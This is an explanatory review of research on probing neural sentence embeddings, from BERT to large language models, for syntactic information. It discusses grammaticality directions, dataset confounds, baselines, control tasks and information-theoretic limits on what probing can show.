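Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformers, the type of network behind BERT and today's large language models. Their search ended in July 2025. Of the 147 articles that used probing, 85% reported recovering syntactic information. The rest had mixed results or failed to recover it.

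The 85% figure is the share of positive verdicts and doesn't measure how accurate the probes were. A study whose probe recovers nine out of ten syntactic relations and one whose probe does modestly better than a baseline can both count as successes. Researchers are also more likely to publish successes than failures, as Graichen and colleagues acknowledge. The literature is narrow, too. Across the whole review, 69% of the articles dealt only with English, and BERT accounted for 30% of the individual results, or 58% together with its variants. The evidence that probes can recover syntax from BERT's English embeddings is therefore very strong, but much weaker for most other combinations of model and language.

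Probing succeeded about equally often for every kind of syntactic phenomenon. But Graichen and colleagues found clear differences in studies that tested what models do with sentences instead of probing their vectors. For example, agreement was easier than negation. Judging a probe only as a success or failure is probably too coarse to detect such differences.

The review also covers 56 studies that compared layers. Syntax was most often easiest to recover from the middle layers, as it was for the structural probes. Graichen and colleagues caution that the border between "middle" and "upper" layers is partly subjective, and that most studies also found syntactic information outside the middle layers, though it was weaker there. Even so, a benchmark that uses only the last layer, as Holmes does, probably underestimates how much syntax many models encode.

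### A direction for grammaticality

Most of these probes test for one property at a time, such as number or tense. Two studies from 2026 examine whether models also encode grammaticality in general, regardless of which rule a sentence might break. Both test their probes on BLiMP, a collection of 67 English datasets of minimal pairs, such as "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump".

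Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used about the simplest probe possible. They take the last-layer vector of the final punctuation mark in each sentence and centre these vectors on zero. Then they average the vectors of the grammatical sentences (**μ**₁) and those of the ungrammatical ones (**μ**₀), and subtract:

**θ** = **μ**₁ − **μ**₀

The probe classifies a new sentence with vector **x** as grammatical if **θ** · **x** is above zero. It has no other parameters, so it can't learn a separate rule for each kind of error.

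For the main test, Li and Kim fitted the probe to one BLiMP dataset and tried it on the others, in 25 left-to-right models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. A probe that has learned only about verb agreement should be useless on words like *any* and *ever*, which need a negation or something similar nearby. They counted a probe as successful if it did significantly better than probes fitted to shuffled labels, and by at least 5 points. The share of successful probes averaged 55.9% and ranged from 8% in the smallest model to 94% in Llama-3.1-8B. Leaving out pairs of datasets about the same phenomenon lowered the share by only about 2 points.

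As a check, they also probed the word just before a violation becomes apparent, such as *dogs* in "These dogs likes to jump". Nothing is wrong with the sentence up to that point, and the probes found no signal there, but they did find one at *likes*, the word that breaks the rule.

The probe might instead be detecting improbable sentences, since language models learn to predict text and ungrammatical sentences are rare. Li and Kim therefore trained probes on grammatical sentences to which a model assigns low probability and ungrammatical ones to which it assigns high probability. A probe that relied on probability would then learn to treat improbable sentences as grammatical, but accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points. Plausibility also had a small effect, with probes trained on plausible sentences losing an average of 1.1 points on sentences that make no sense.

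These controls are good evidence that the direction **θ** is related to grammar, but the signal is weak. The five models with the clearest results averaged 66.6% accuracy in English, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy only slightly above 55% can count as "success" on a dataset.

Accuracy was higher in the other study, *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, which trained a logistic regression on the sentences with inserted, deleted or shuffled words and used each model's best layer. In all six models, that layer was between about a third and two thirds of the way up. BLiMP's errors are much subtler than a shuffled sentence, so good results on BLiMP can't come from recognising the kinds of errors used in training.

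A natural baseline for the probe is the probability that the model assigns to a sentence. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe scored the grammatical sentence higher in about 84% of BLiMP's pairs, compared with 78% for probability. The difference is larger when the sentences don't come in pairs. A long grammatical sentence full of rare words can be less probable than a short one with a mistake, so probability is a poor guide to whether a single sentence is grammatical. On CoLA, the chance that a randomly chosen acceptable sentence outscored a randomly chosen unacceptable one was about 0.81 for the probe and 0.69 for probability, where guessing would give 0.5.

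In all six models, however, probability did better than the probe on BLiMP's pairs about ellipsis (leaving out words that the context supplies) and about agreement between a pronoun such as *themselves* and the noun it refers to. Probability was also better at favoring plausible sentences, such as "The actor won the award" over "The actor won the battle". This last result supports the probe, because both sentences are grammatical and a grammaticality probe should not favor either.

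Both studies also tested English probes on other languages. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, the English probe usually did better than probability, but often only slightly. For Llama-3.1-8B, the chance of ranking two sentences correctly was 0.74 with the probe and 0.65 with probability in Swedish, and 0.63 and 0.59 in Japanese. Probes trained on other languages transferred less well than the English ones. Li and Kim found that transfer from English worked almost as well as training on the target language in two Llama models, but far less well in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B. So only some language models seem to have a direction for grammaticality that works across languages.

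### Can syntax and meaning be separated?

If a sentence vector contains both syntax and meaning, it may be possible to remove one and keep the other. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* tests this on DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, using sentences that Gemini and ChatGPT wrote to fit templates of part-of-speech tags. For example, "We must carefully observe the rules" and "We can barely see the stars" fit the same template but have unrelated meanings. Averaging the vectors of many such sentences should cancel out their meanings and leave the syntax they share.

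The researchers obtain a vector for meaning in a similar way. They translate the sentence into six languages and average the vectors of the translations, which share a meaning but not a grammar. To remove either kind of information from a sentence vector **x**, they subtract the part of it that points in the direction of the average **c**:

**x** − (**x** · **c** / |**c**|²) **c**

Two tests then measure what is left. For syntax, a linear probe has to identify the sentence's template. For meaning, the researchers look for the sentence's paraphrase among those of all the sentences ("The rules must be followed with care", in this case) and check whether it is one of the three with the most similar vectors. The table gives the best result from any layer:

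| What they removed | Template identified | Paraphrase in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 85% | 85% |
| the sentence's meaning vector | 85% | 66% |
| the sentence's syntax vector | 10% | 90% |
| another sentence's meaning vector | 85% | 83% |
| another template's syntax vector | 81% | 85% |

The drop to 10% is expected, because the syntax vector is an average of the class that the probe has to identify. It is more informative that removing one kind of information leaves the other intact. Removing a sentence's meaning vector leaves its template as easy to identify as before, and removing its syntax vector makes its paraphrase slightly easier to find.

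A second measure compares which sentences are close neighbours in the original set with which are close neighbours among the paraphrases. By this measure, removing the meaning vectors again had little effect on syntax, but removing the syntax vectors weakened the match between paraphrases, especially in the middle layers. Whether syntax can be removed without affecting meaning therefore depends on the measure. Meaning may depend partly on syntax, since who did what to whom involves both.

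In the same comparison, sentences with the same template are similar from the first layer to the last, while paraphrases become similar only towards the middle. In the middle layers, the syntax and meaning vectors together account for at most about 40% of a sentence vector's squared length. A sequence of part-of-speech tags is also a limited definition of syntax, because it doesn't record which words belong together.

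### Word meaning with context on both sides

Waldis and colleagues blamed the poor results of left-to-right models on the missing right-hand context. In *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when such a model gets that context. This matters for text embeddings because one way to build an embedding model is to convert a left-to-right language model. Feng and colleagues used two Llama models, with 1.3 and 7 billion parameters, converted with a recipe called LLM2Vec. The model first gains access to the words on both sides and learns to fill in hidden words. Contrastive learning then moves the vectors of matching texts closer together and those of other texts further apart.

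One task uses five-word sentences with a subject, a verb and an object. The probe gets the vector of one word and has to predict a property of another, such as whether the object is a living thing. In the original Llama, a word's vector can't draw on later words, so the vectors of words before the object did little to help predict its properties. Letting the model use words on both sides fixed this, but it made the vectors worse at representing earlier words, and accuracy on the subject declined with distance from it. After contrastive learning, accuracy stayed high at every position.

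Results were similar for probes that classified verbs by whether they describe an action with a natural endpoint, and by whether they describe something that lasts. Giving the models access to context on both sides of a word lowered accuracy, but contrastive learning then raised it above its original level. After that, the larger Llama did better than both versions of BERT. In predicting human ratings of how concrete a word is, however, the original Llama models were already about as good as BERT, and conversion brought no consistent gain. The lack of right-hand context is therefore a handicap for only some properties of words.

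Conversion also changed how easy the information is to use. In another task, the probe decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Feng and colleagues gave it either the two full vectors, the differences between them, or their cosine similarity. The choice of input made little difference for the original models. After contrastive learning, cosine similarity gave the most consistent results, and with the smaller Llama it was the only input that beat both versions of BERT. This suggests that the training made the distances between vectors reflect word meaning more directly, which matters for search and other uses that compare embeddings without training a classifier.

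## Which confounds remain in probing datasets?

A probing dataset can contain artifacts even when its questions are simple. Shortcuts remain even in carefully built datasets, and the usual baselines detect only some of them.

### What each baseline can detect

Conneau and colleagues ran baselines of increasing strength on their ten tasks:

| Baseline | What it uses | What a high score points to |
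|---|---|---|
| Most common label | how often each label occurs | unbalanced classes |
| Sentence length | the number of words | a link between length and label |
| Word counts | which words occur, each as a separate unit | particular words that go with one label |
| Averaged word vectors | which words occur and which other words they resemble | kinds of words that go with one label |
| Untrained encoder | word vectors, mixed in sequence by a network with random weights | cues in the words and their rough order |

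The next table gives their accuracy, but leaves out the method of always guessing the most common label, which is 50% accurate on the two-class tasks. Both encoders are BiLSTM-max networks, one with random weights and one trained to translate English into German.

| Task | Length | Word counts | Averages | Untrained | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 100 | 22.7 | 66.6 | 73.3 | 79.9 |
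| Word content | 0.2 | 97.8 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 56.0 |
| Bigram shift | 50.6 | 49.5 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 72.1 |
| Tree depth | 18.1 | 24.1 | 37.1 | 46.2 | 52.3 |
| Top constituents | 9.3 | 41.9 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 82.2 |
| Tense | 56.5 | 77.7 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 90.5 |
| Subject number | 50.3 | 68.9 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.9 |
| Object number | 50.1 | 64.0 | 79.8 | 81.9 | 89.5 |
| Semantic odd man out | 50.2 | 38.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.4 |
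| Coordination inversion | 50.0 | 50.5 | 54.8 | 68.3 | 76.2 |

The baselines change which results look impressive. The translation encoder scores much higher on tense than on coordination inversion, but it beats the untrained encoder by only 1.3 points on tense, compared with 7.9 on coordination inversion.

Averaged word vectors beat word counts by 26 points on the top constituents task, which tests for information about sentence structure. Conneau and colleagues suggest that the vectors reveal what kinds of words a sentence contains, which gives clues to its structure. For example, one of the task's 20 classes consists of questions such as "How long before you leave us again?", which always contain a word like *how* or *what* and often an auxiliary verb.

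### Redundancy in ordinary prose

In the tense task, the word-count baseline relies on verbs such as *sensed* and *lied* for the past and *chuckles* and *frowns* for the present. Because the main-verb forms differ between the training and test sets, these cues come from the other verbs in the sentence.

Averaged vectors can use the same cue, and a little algebra shows how. Let a sentence have *n* words with vectors *v*₁, …, *v*ₙ. A linear probe with weights *w* and constant *b* computes

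*w* · (1/*n*) Σᵢ *v*ᵢ + *b* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*w* · *v*ᵢ) + *b*

This is a vote in which each word contributes its own score, *w* · *v*ᵢ. Suppose that past-tense verbs score +1, present-tense verbs −1 and all other words 0, that *b* is 0, and that a positive total means "past". Two invented sentences show when the vote works:

- "Tom opened the door and sat down." Both verbs are in the past tense, so the result is 2/7 and the probe correctly answers "past".
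- "Tom said that owls hunt at night and sleep by day." The main verb is *said*, but *hunt* and *sleep* outvote it. The result is −1/11 and the probe wrongly answers "present".

In 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb's tense is also the majority tense, so a probe that always chose each sentence's majority tense would score about 95%, more than the translation encoder does. A linear probe on the averages reaches 87.8%, and the small neural network in the table reaches 89.1%. None of the tense scores in the table is high enough to show that an encoder identifies the main verb.

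The subject-number and object-number tasks are less redundant. The subject's number matches the majority of nouns in 75.9% of sentences, and the object's number does in 78.7%. The translation encoder scores 15 and 11 points above these figures, so it must use something besides the majority. The averaged word embeddings must also use something else, since they score 82.1% on subject number. They may be picking up verb forms such as *were*.

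Conneau and colleagues don't regard redundancy as a confound, because it is a normal feature of language. That is reasonable if the question is whether a probe can recover tense from embeddings of ordinary prose. But they also write that solving these tasks correctly requires structural information about the main clause, and redundancy undermines that stronger claim. About 480 of the 10,000 test sentences for tense are exceptions to this redundancy, which is enough to report a separate score for them.

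### Labels that repeat a parser's mistakes

The labels can also be wrong. In the subject number task, 88.0% of the 200 parser labels checked were correct, which sets the task's upper bound.

The probe scored 95.1% when the encoder was trained to write out the same parser's trees. Even if it matched every correct label, it must have matched wrong labels in at least 7.1% of the sentences, which is more than half of the parser's errors. Sampling error can't explain this, because with 200 sentences the parser's true accuracy could plausibly be as high as 92.5%, but not 95.1%.

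A probe can match a wrong label only by repeating the parser's mistake. Suppose the parser often labels the wrong noun as the subject when a long phrase separates the subject from its verb. An encoder trained on the parser's trees can learn to make the same mistake, which the test then counts as correct. Random label errors would make all encoders look worse, but systematic errors like these can also change their ranking.

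At least part of the parse-tree encoder's lead is real, however. On bigram shift, whose labels come from swapping two words rather than from the parser, it scored 82.1%, the best result of any BiLSTM-max encoder. A score above the bound also doesn't prove that an encoder copied the parser, since even the untrained encoder exceeds the bound on tense.

### What an untrained encoder can do

The untrained encoder outscores the NLI-trained encoder of the same design on all ten tasks. Anyone who compared the NLI encoder only with chance would credit its training with information that the word vectors and the network's design already supplied. The word vectors were trained on a large amount of text, and Conneau and colleagues point out that repeatedly multiplying them by a random matrix gives the network a rough record of position.

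Wieting and Kiela (2019) found in *No Training Required* that random encoders also do well on downstream tasks. Their simplest method expands each word vector from 300 numbers to 4,096 by multiplying it by a fixed random matrix, then pools the results. On ten SentEval tasks, the best random method for each task averaged only 1.7 points below a version of InferSent that they trained themselves, and 0.4 points above skip-thought, which had taken about a month to train but used older word vectors.

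Embedding size explains part of this. A classifier with 4,096 inputs has more adjustable weights than one with 300, which helps whatever the inputs contain. On question classification, the random matrix raised accuracy from 81.5% to 88.8%. Wieting and Kiela therefore recommend comparing an encoder with random vectors of the same size. By that standard, the 300-number averages in the table above are too weak a baseline for the larger encoders.

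### The odd-man-out puzzle

Spotting the replaced words in the semantic odd man out task should require some understanding of meaning, yet the untrained BiLSTM-max encoder scores 73.3%. Six of the seven trained versions score between 73.2% and 73.6%, and the seventh, trained on NLI, scores 62.1%. Approximate information about word position shouldn't help, because the replaced word can be anywhere in the sentence.

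Conneau and colleagues compared people's judgments with the labels from a probe on the untrained encoder, on the same sentences. People tended to accept sentences, rating 62% as unmodified when only 48% were. The probe labelled 83% as modified when only 52% were, so it must have mislabelled at least 31% of the sentences, or about two thirds of the originals. It correctly labelled "I didn't come here to reunite you" as modified (the original verb was *undermine*), but people saw nothing wrong with the sentence. The researchers could find no clear reason why the probe labelled so many good originals as modified.

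These errors suggest that the probe detects some statistical pattern rather than implausible meanings. The pattern seems to depend on how the encoder combines its word vectors. BiLSTM-last, which keeps only the final vector, scores 51.1% untrained and at most 55.6% after training.

One possible source is padding, the dummy symbols added to make all sentences in a batch the same length. Wieting and Kiela report that the published InferSent, also a BiLSTM-max encoder, included padding when it pooled its vectors. A sentence's embedding can then depend on which other sentences are in its batch, which could introduce a cue unrelated to meaning. This may have affected the odd-man-out scores, but that is a guess.

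### Test items that repeat the training data

Conneau and colleagues kept the target words in their training and test data separate, but many edge probing datasets don't. In *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) looked for repeated items in 17 edge probing datasets. If *Google* always has the label "organisation" in the training data, for example, a probe can memorise that label and needs no information about the sentence.

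A probe could correctly answer 98.1% of the part-of-speech test items in the OntoNotes corpus in this way, and 89.7% of those in the English Web Treebank, but only 5.2% of the items in one of the proto-role datasets. When these items were removed, a linear probe's accuracy on parts of speech in the English Web Treebank fell from about 94% to 79.7% with BERT, and from about 63% to 25.9% with a copy of BERT that had random weights. The gap between the two models grew from about 31 points to 54.

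BERT also had a clear advantage on most of the other datasets after filtering. However, a linear probe with either encoder did no better than guessing on a set of difficult pronouns, and BERT led by only 1.3 points at predicting whether two words share a dependency edge in the Penn Treebank.

The filtered comparison is strong evidence that pretraining adds information, but weaker evidence that BERT's vectors encode the context. Filtering leaves words that never occurred in the probe's training data or had several labels there. For an unseen word, a random encoder gives the probe no useful information, but even a fixed, context-free vector from pretraining would. Comparing BERT's vectors with its own context-free vectors would separate the effect of context from that of pretraining.

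### Trees for nonsense sentences

Structural probes have a different problem, because meaning can help predict a parse tree. In a sentence about a dog, a bone and chewing, the likely subject and object are obvious without any grammar. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) tested whether probes depend on such clues by using "Jabberwocky" sentences, in which words are replaced with pseudowords that look like English but mean nothing.

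"Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?" (Hall Maudslay and Cotterell, 2021) replaces nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the test sentences of the English Web Treebank with pseudowords, wherever one with the same grammatical form is available. "The dog chases the cats" might become "The prake glims the struds" (an invented example). The parse tree stays the same, so a probe that relied only on syntax should do equally well on both versions.

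They trained two probes on normal sentences, using vectors from the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. The structural probe and the perceptron probe both predict distances between words, but the perceptron probe is trained directly to predict the right tree. Two of their baselines ignore the words. The path baseline connects each word to the next, and the majority baseline builds one tree for each sentence length from the most common edges in training sentences of that length.

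With the perceptron probe, the three models lost an average of 15.4 UUAS points on the nonsense sentences. BERT still beat a baseline of context-free vectors by 20.4 points. For the structural probe, the measure was the rank correlation between true and predicted distances:

| Comparison | Normal sentences | Nonsense sentences |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's lead over the majority baseline | 0.078 | 0.037 |
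| RoBERTa's lead over the majority baseline | 0.074 | 0.017 |

BERT thus lost 53% of its lead and RoBERTa 77%. GPT-2 fell to 0.580, just below the path baseline's 0.584.

The baselines do well partly because the task ignores the direction and label of each dependency. Without these, a sentence of *n* words has *n*^(*n*−2) possible trees, which is only 125 for a five-word sentence, and some trees are much more common than others. With direction and the treebank's 36 relation labels, a five-word sentence has over a billion possible trees.

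Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that the probes use meaning, but not that the models lack knowledge of syntax. The probes learned from normal sentences and may rely on clues available there. A fair test of the models would also require training the probes on nonsense sentences, and there were too few pseudowords for that. Some of the drop in performance may also come from how the models split words. When a model split a word into pieces, the probe used only the first piece's vector, and models probably split pseudowords more often than real words.

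### Neighbouring words as a cue

Even without clues from meaning, a probe may be able to predict grammatical structure from the adjacent words. In *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) trained a small network to predict a word's neighbours from that word's BERT vector alone, choosing from a vocabulary of 8,282 words. At the best layer for each position, it predicted the next word correctly 62.3% of the time and the previous word 51.2%. With BERT's context-free starting vectors, accuracy was about 12% or less.

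If the vector for *hobbits* reveals that the previous word is *the*, a part-of-speech probe could learn that words after *the* are usually nouns or adjectives, even if the vector contains nothing that corresponds to "noun". Kunz and Kuhlmann call this the context-only hypothesis and argue that researchers who claim to find linguistic structure should be able to reject it.

None of the usual baselines can show whether a probe relies on linguistic knowledge in the embedding or only on the identities of neighbouring words. Context-free vectors contain no information about the neighbours, so beating them shows only that context helps. An untrained LSTM does mix in information about the neighbours, but a trained model could beat it just by encoding their identities more accurately.

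The hypothesis also offers another explanation for why different layers suit different tasks. Early layers are good at predicting parts of speech, and adjacent words are easiest to recover from them. Words two or three places away are easiest to recover from the middle layers, which do best on syntax.

The network correctly identified words three places away only 14.7% of the time. Neighbouring words could therefore plausibly explain a probe's success on adjacent words, but they are a much weaker explanation for its success on distant ones.

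### Distance, depth and intervening nouns

Diego-Simón and colleagues tested whether structural probes can handle words that are far apart. They trained probes on Llama-2, Mistral and BERT-large with ordinary text, then tested them on 80,000 generated sentences that varied one difficulty at a time. They also tested the polar probe, which also predicts each edge's type and direction.

One experiment put adverbs between a subject and its verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", to vary only the distance between them. A distance of three words lowered accuracy on the subject–verb edge by about 40 points.

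The polar probe also makes errors when another noun comes between the subject and the verb. In "The keys to the cabinet are big", it tends to connect *are* to both *keys* and *cabinet*. It did worse when the two nouns had the same number, so that either could have been the subject, and when the verb had the wrong form. People make similar mistakes, but a single phrase like *to the cabinet* rarely confuses them about what the subject is.

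In ordinary text, accuracy also fell for words deeper in the tree, and at a depth of ten the probes did no better than the models' raw vectors, which use no trained matrix. To vary depth without changing distance, the researchers used sentences such as "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves". The innermost pair, *fox* and *protects*, is always adjacent, but accuracy on it still fell as they added levels. The raw vectors did as well as the probes on this pair, probably because the words are adjacent. Within a single sentence, however, the inner pairs were easier than the outer ones despite being deeper, so distance seems to matter more than depth.

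Word predictability had little effect on accuracy. From this, Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that probes should cope better with nonsense than with long or deep dependencies. This seems to conflict with the "Jabberwocky" results, but those involve pseudowords, which have no meaning, whereas an unexpected real word still has a familiar meaning and grammatical form.

Over ordinary text as a whole, structural probes recover edges far more accurately than either the raw vectors or a baseline that connects words by their position, so the tests don't show that the probes fail. The bias towards short links may come from the probes' training data, in which most edges join adjacent words. Alternatively, the models may store syntax in a form that a linear probe distorts, or they may get some of the structure wrong. The tests can't distinguish between these explanations.

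The August 2026 study by Vigneaux and colleagues, which scored each type of dependency separately, puts numbers on the effects of distance and of varied head words. Across 42 relations, their formula for the share of edges that a structural probe recovers from BERT-base is

share ≈ 1.045 − 0.252 *m* + 0.163 *s* − 0.082 *H*

Here *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of the distance between the two words. *H* measures how varied the head words are, counting words with similar meanings as partly the same. The formula accounts for 74% of the variation between relations. If the other two factors stay the same, doubling the typical distance lowers the predicted share by about 17 points. All five models tested showed the same pattern.

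Vigneaux and colleagues also checked whether the treebank or the scoring method alone could produce this pattern, by repeating the analysis on a version of RoBERTa pretrained on sentences with their words in random order. The probe recovered at most 9.3% of the edges, compared with 81.5% for BERT-base, and the effect of distance almost disappeared. This is good evidence that the pattern depends on what a model learns from word order. It also shows that knowing which words tend to occur in the same sentence isn't enough to recover the trees. But it doesn't rule out the context-only hypothesis, because the shuffled model evidently lacked even the information about which words were adjacent. The probe would have recovered 48.9% of the edges in this treebank just by connecting each word to the next.

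## Does a probing score measure the embedding or the classifier?

A probe learns from labelled examples, so its score depends on what it has learned as well as on what the embedding contains. This would be true even if the dataset had no shortcuts.

Suppose an encoder stores a code number for each word of a sentence, in order. The vector contains everything needed to work out the tense of the main verb, but nothing in it is arranged by tense. A large neural network used as a probe could still learn, with enough labelled sentences, which numbers stand for past-tense verbs and how to find the main clause. The probe would in effect have become a parser, and its accuracy would reveal little about the encoder. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from an embedding that preserves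 the whole sentence.

A probe that is as simple as possible, such as a linear classifier, can miss information that the encoder stores in a non-linear form. A low score may then result from the classifier's limits rather than from a lack of information in the embedding.

### Untrained encoders and smaller training sets

Giving a probe vectors from an untrained encoder can show how much the probe learns for itself. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, trained LSTM encoders on several tasks, including translation and language modelling (predicting words from their context), and compared them with LSTMs whose weights they left random. A probe with 1,000 hidden units took the vector of one word and predicted either its part of speech or its supertag, a label that records how the word combines with others. In "she was running the office",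 the supertag of *running* shows that it needs an object on its right and a subject on its left. The data contains 45 parts of speech and 1,327 supertags.

Zhang and Bowman trained the probes on all the labelled sentences, on 10% of them, and on 1% (about 400 sentences). The table compares one untrained LSTM with a language model that reads in both directions, using the better layer of each. The baseline gives every word its most frequent label in the probe's training data.

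| Task | Probe's training data | Baseline | Untrained LSTM | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 100% | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.9 |
| Part of speech | 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.1 |
| Part of speech | 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| Supertag | 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 |
| Supertag | 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| Supertag | 1% | 62.3 | 60.9 | 83.9 |

When the classifier is trained on all of its data, training the encoder on 63 million sentences seems to add only 3.2 points on parts of speech over an untrained encoder. With 1% of the classifier's data, the gap is 20.3 points, and the untrained encoder does worse than the baseline.

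The results for the word vectors below the LSTM layers help to explain this. With all the labelled data, a probe on random word vectors scored 90.2% on part-of-speech tagging, and a probe on the language model's trained word vectors scored 90.6%. A random vector contains no information about a word's grammar, but it identifies the word, so the probe can learn which label goes with it. With 1% of the data, the score fell to 79.1% for random vectors and 89.7% for trained ones. Many test words are then new to the probe, and random vectors don't help it label them.

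Zhang and Bowman suspected that probes on the untrained LSTM also memorised combinations of neighbouring words. To test this, they trained probes to identify a nearby word from a single vector, choosing from about 1,000 fairly common words. The probes were more accurate on the untrained LSTMs than on any trained one. The trained encoders do better on grammar, then, even though their vectors preserve less about which words are nearby. For LSTMs, this is good evidence against Kunz and Kuhlmann's context-only hypothesis, which holds that a probe succeeds just by identifying the neighbouring words. It doesn't settle the matter for BERT, which Zhang and Bowman did not test.

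Training the probe on less data exposes memorisation, but there is no obvious right amount to use. The two encoders look similar with 100% of the training data and completely different with 1%, and both results are correct.

### Control tasks, step by step

Hewitt and Liang measured a probe's capacity to memorise more directly, by giving it a task with nothing else to learn. For part of speech, their control task works as follows:

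1. List every word type, meaning every distinct word form, in the corpus.
2. Draw one of the 45 parts of speech at random for each type, with the same frequencies as in the real data. *Dog* might become a preposition and *the* a past-tense verb.
3. Relabel the corpus, so that every occurrence of *dog* is a preposition, whatever the sentence.
4. Train a probe of the same design on the same frozen vectors with these labels, and test it on new sentences.
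5. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

Nothing about English predicts that *dog* is a preposition, so the probe has to recognise the word and memorise its label. It can only guess the labels of words that were not in its training data.

Dependency edge prediction needs a different kind of random label, because the probe picks each word's head from the words of the sentence. Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: its head is the word itself, the first word of the sentence, or the last. If *cats* gets the second rule, its head in "The dog that chased the cats barks" is *The*.

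The vectors come from the first contextual layer of ELMo, and the roughly 40,000 sentences come from the Penn Treebank. The simplest probe for edges is bilinear, meaning it scores a pair of words by combining their vectors through a single matrix. Hidden layers have 1,000 units unless the table gives another number, and selectivity is calculated before rounding.

| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
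|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Part of speech | one hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependency edges | bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges | one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency edges | two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

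Adding a hidden layer to the probe raises accuracy by 0.1 points on part-of-speech tagging and by 21.6 points on the control task, so the extra capacity mostly helps the probe memorise. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely lowers tagging accuracy and makes the probe much more selective, so probes of the usual size are far larger than this task requires.

The results for dependency edges are less clear. The larger probes gain 3 to 5 points on the real task, and Hewitt and Liang accept that some of this gain may come from syntactic information that a bilinear probe can't extract. Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have scored well by memorising.

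They also tried other ways of restraining the probes. Penalising large weights helped, and so did training part-of-speech probes on fewer sentences. Dropout, the most popular method at the time, randomly switches off some of a network's units during training. It mostly failed to make probes with hidden layers more selective, but it raised the bilinear probe's selectivity from 6.6 to 16.7.

Selectivity can also change a comparison between embeddings. These are the results for parts of speech from ELMo's two contextual layers and from an untrained LSTM that reads ELMo's context-free vectors:

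| Vectors | Linear: accuracy | Linear: selectivity | Hidden layer: accuracy | Hidden layer: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

Probes on layer 1 are slightly more accurate than probes on layer 2, and when the probes have a hidden layer, those on layer 2 are no more accurate than those on the untrained network. But layer 2 clearly has the highest selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to read from layer 2, so a probe that still reaches 97% accuracy there must rely more on a real representation of parts of speech.

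That is plausible, but layer 2's higher selectivity comes entirely from the control task. From layer 1 to layer 2, the linear probe's accuracy falls by 0.6 points on the real task and from 71.2% to 65.2% on the control task. Selectivity would also rise if an encoder discarded word identity without gaining any grammatical information. Selectivity is therefore safer for comparing two probes on one embedding than for comparing two embeddings.

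### Can an embedding contain more than its sentence?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the advice to use simple or selective probes. They start from a definition. If probing is meant to find out how much information an embedding contains about a label, the natural measure is mutual information:

*I*(*T*;*R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T*|*R*)

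Here *T* is the label, such as a part of speech, and *R* is the embedding. The entropy *H*(*T*) is the average uncertainty, in bits, about a word's label, and *H*(*T*|*R*) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows the embedding. For English parts of speech, *H*(*T*) was 3.61 bits in their data, and their best probe on BERT's vectors left 0.23 bits. By this estimate, the vectors supply 3.38 bits, or 94% of the information needed to determine the label.

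Nobody can calculate *H*(*T*|*R*) exactly, because that would require the true probability of every label given every vector. A probe supplies estimated probabilities *q* instead. Its average loss in bits, the cross-entropy, is the true remaining uncertainty plus an error that can't be negative:

*H_q*(*T*|*R*) = *H*(*T*|*R*) + error

Subtracting the probe's loss from *H*(*T*) therefore underestimates the information by the size of the error. If one probe has a loss of 0.40 bits and another 0.23, the second gives the more accurate estimate, however large that probe is. On this view, the best probe is always the one that predicts best, and extracting the information is no different from learning the task.

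The same reasoning has an awkward consequence. An encoder computes *R* from the sentence *S* and nothing else, so anyone who has the sentence could compute the embedding too. The embedding can't reveal anything about the label that the sentence doesn't:

*I*(*T*;*R*) ≤ *I*(*T*;*S*)

This follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem that says processing can lose information but never add it. If the encoder never gives two different sentences the same vectors, the sentence can in principle be recovered from its vectors, so no information is lost. BERT's vectors then contain exactly as much information about syntax as the plain text, and so do those of an untrained encoder that also keeps sentences apart. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the embedding.

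An embedding keeps all the information in a sentence only if different sentences get different embeddings. Averages of word vectors violate this assumption because they discard word order, and no probe can recover the lost information. The assumption is reasonable for contextual word vectors, since two different sentences are extremely unlikely to get exactly the same vectors.

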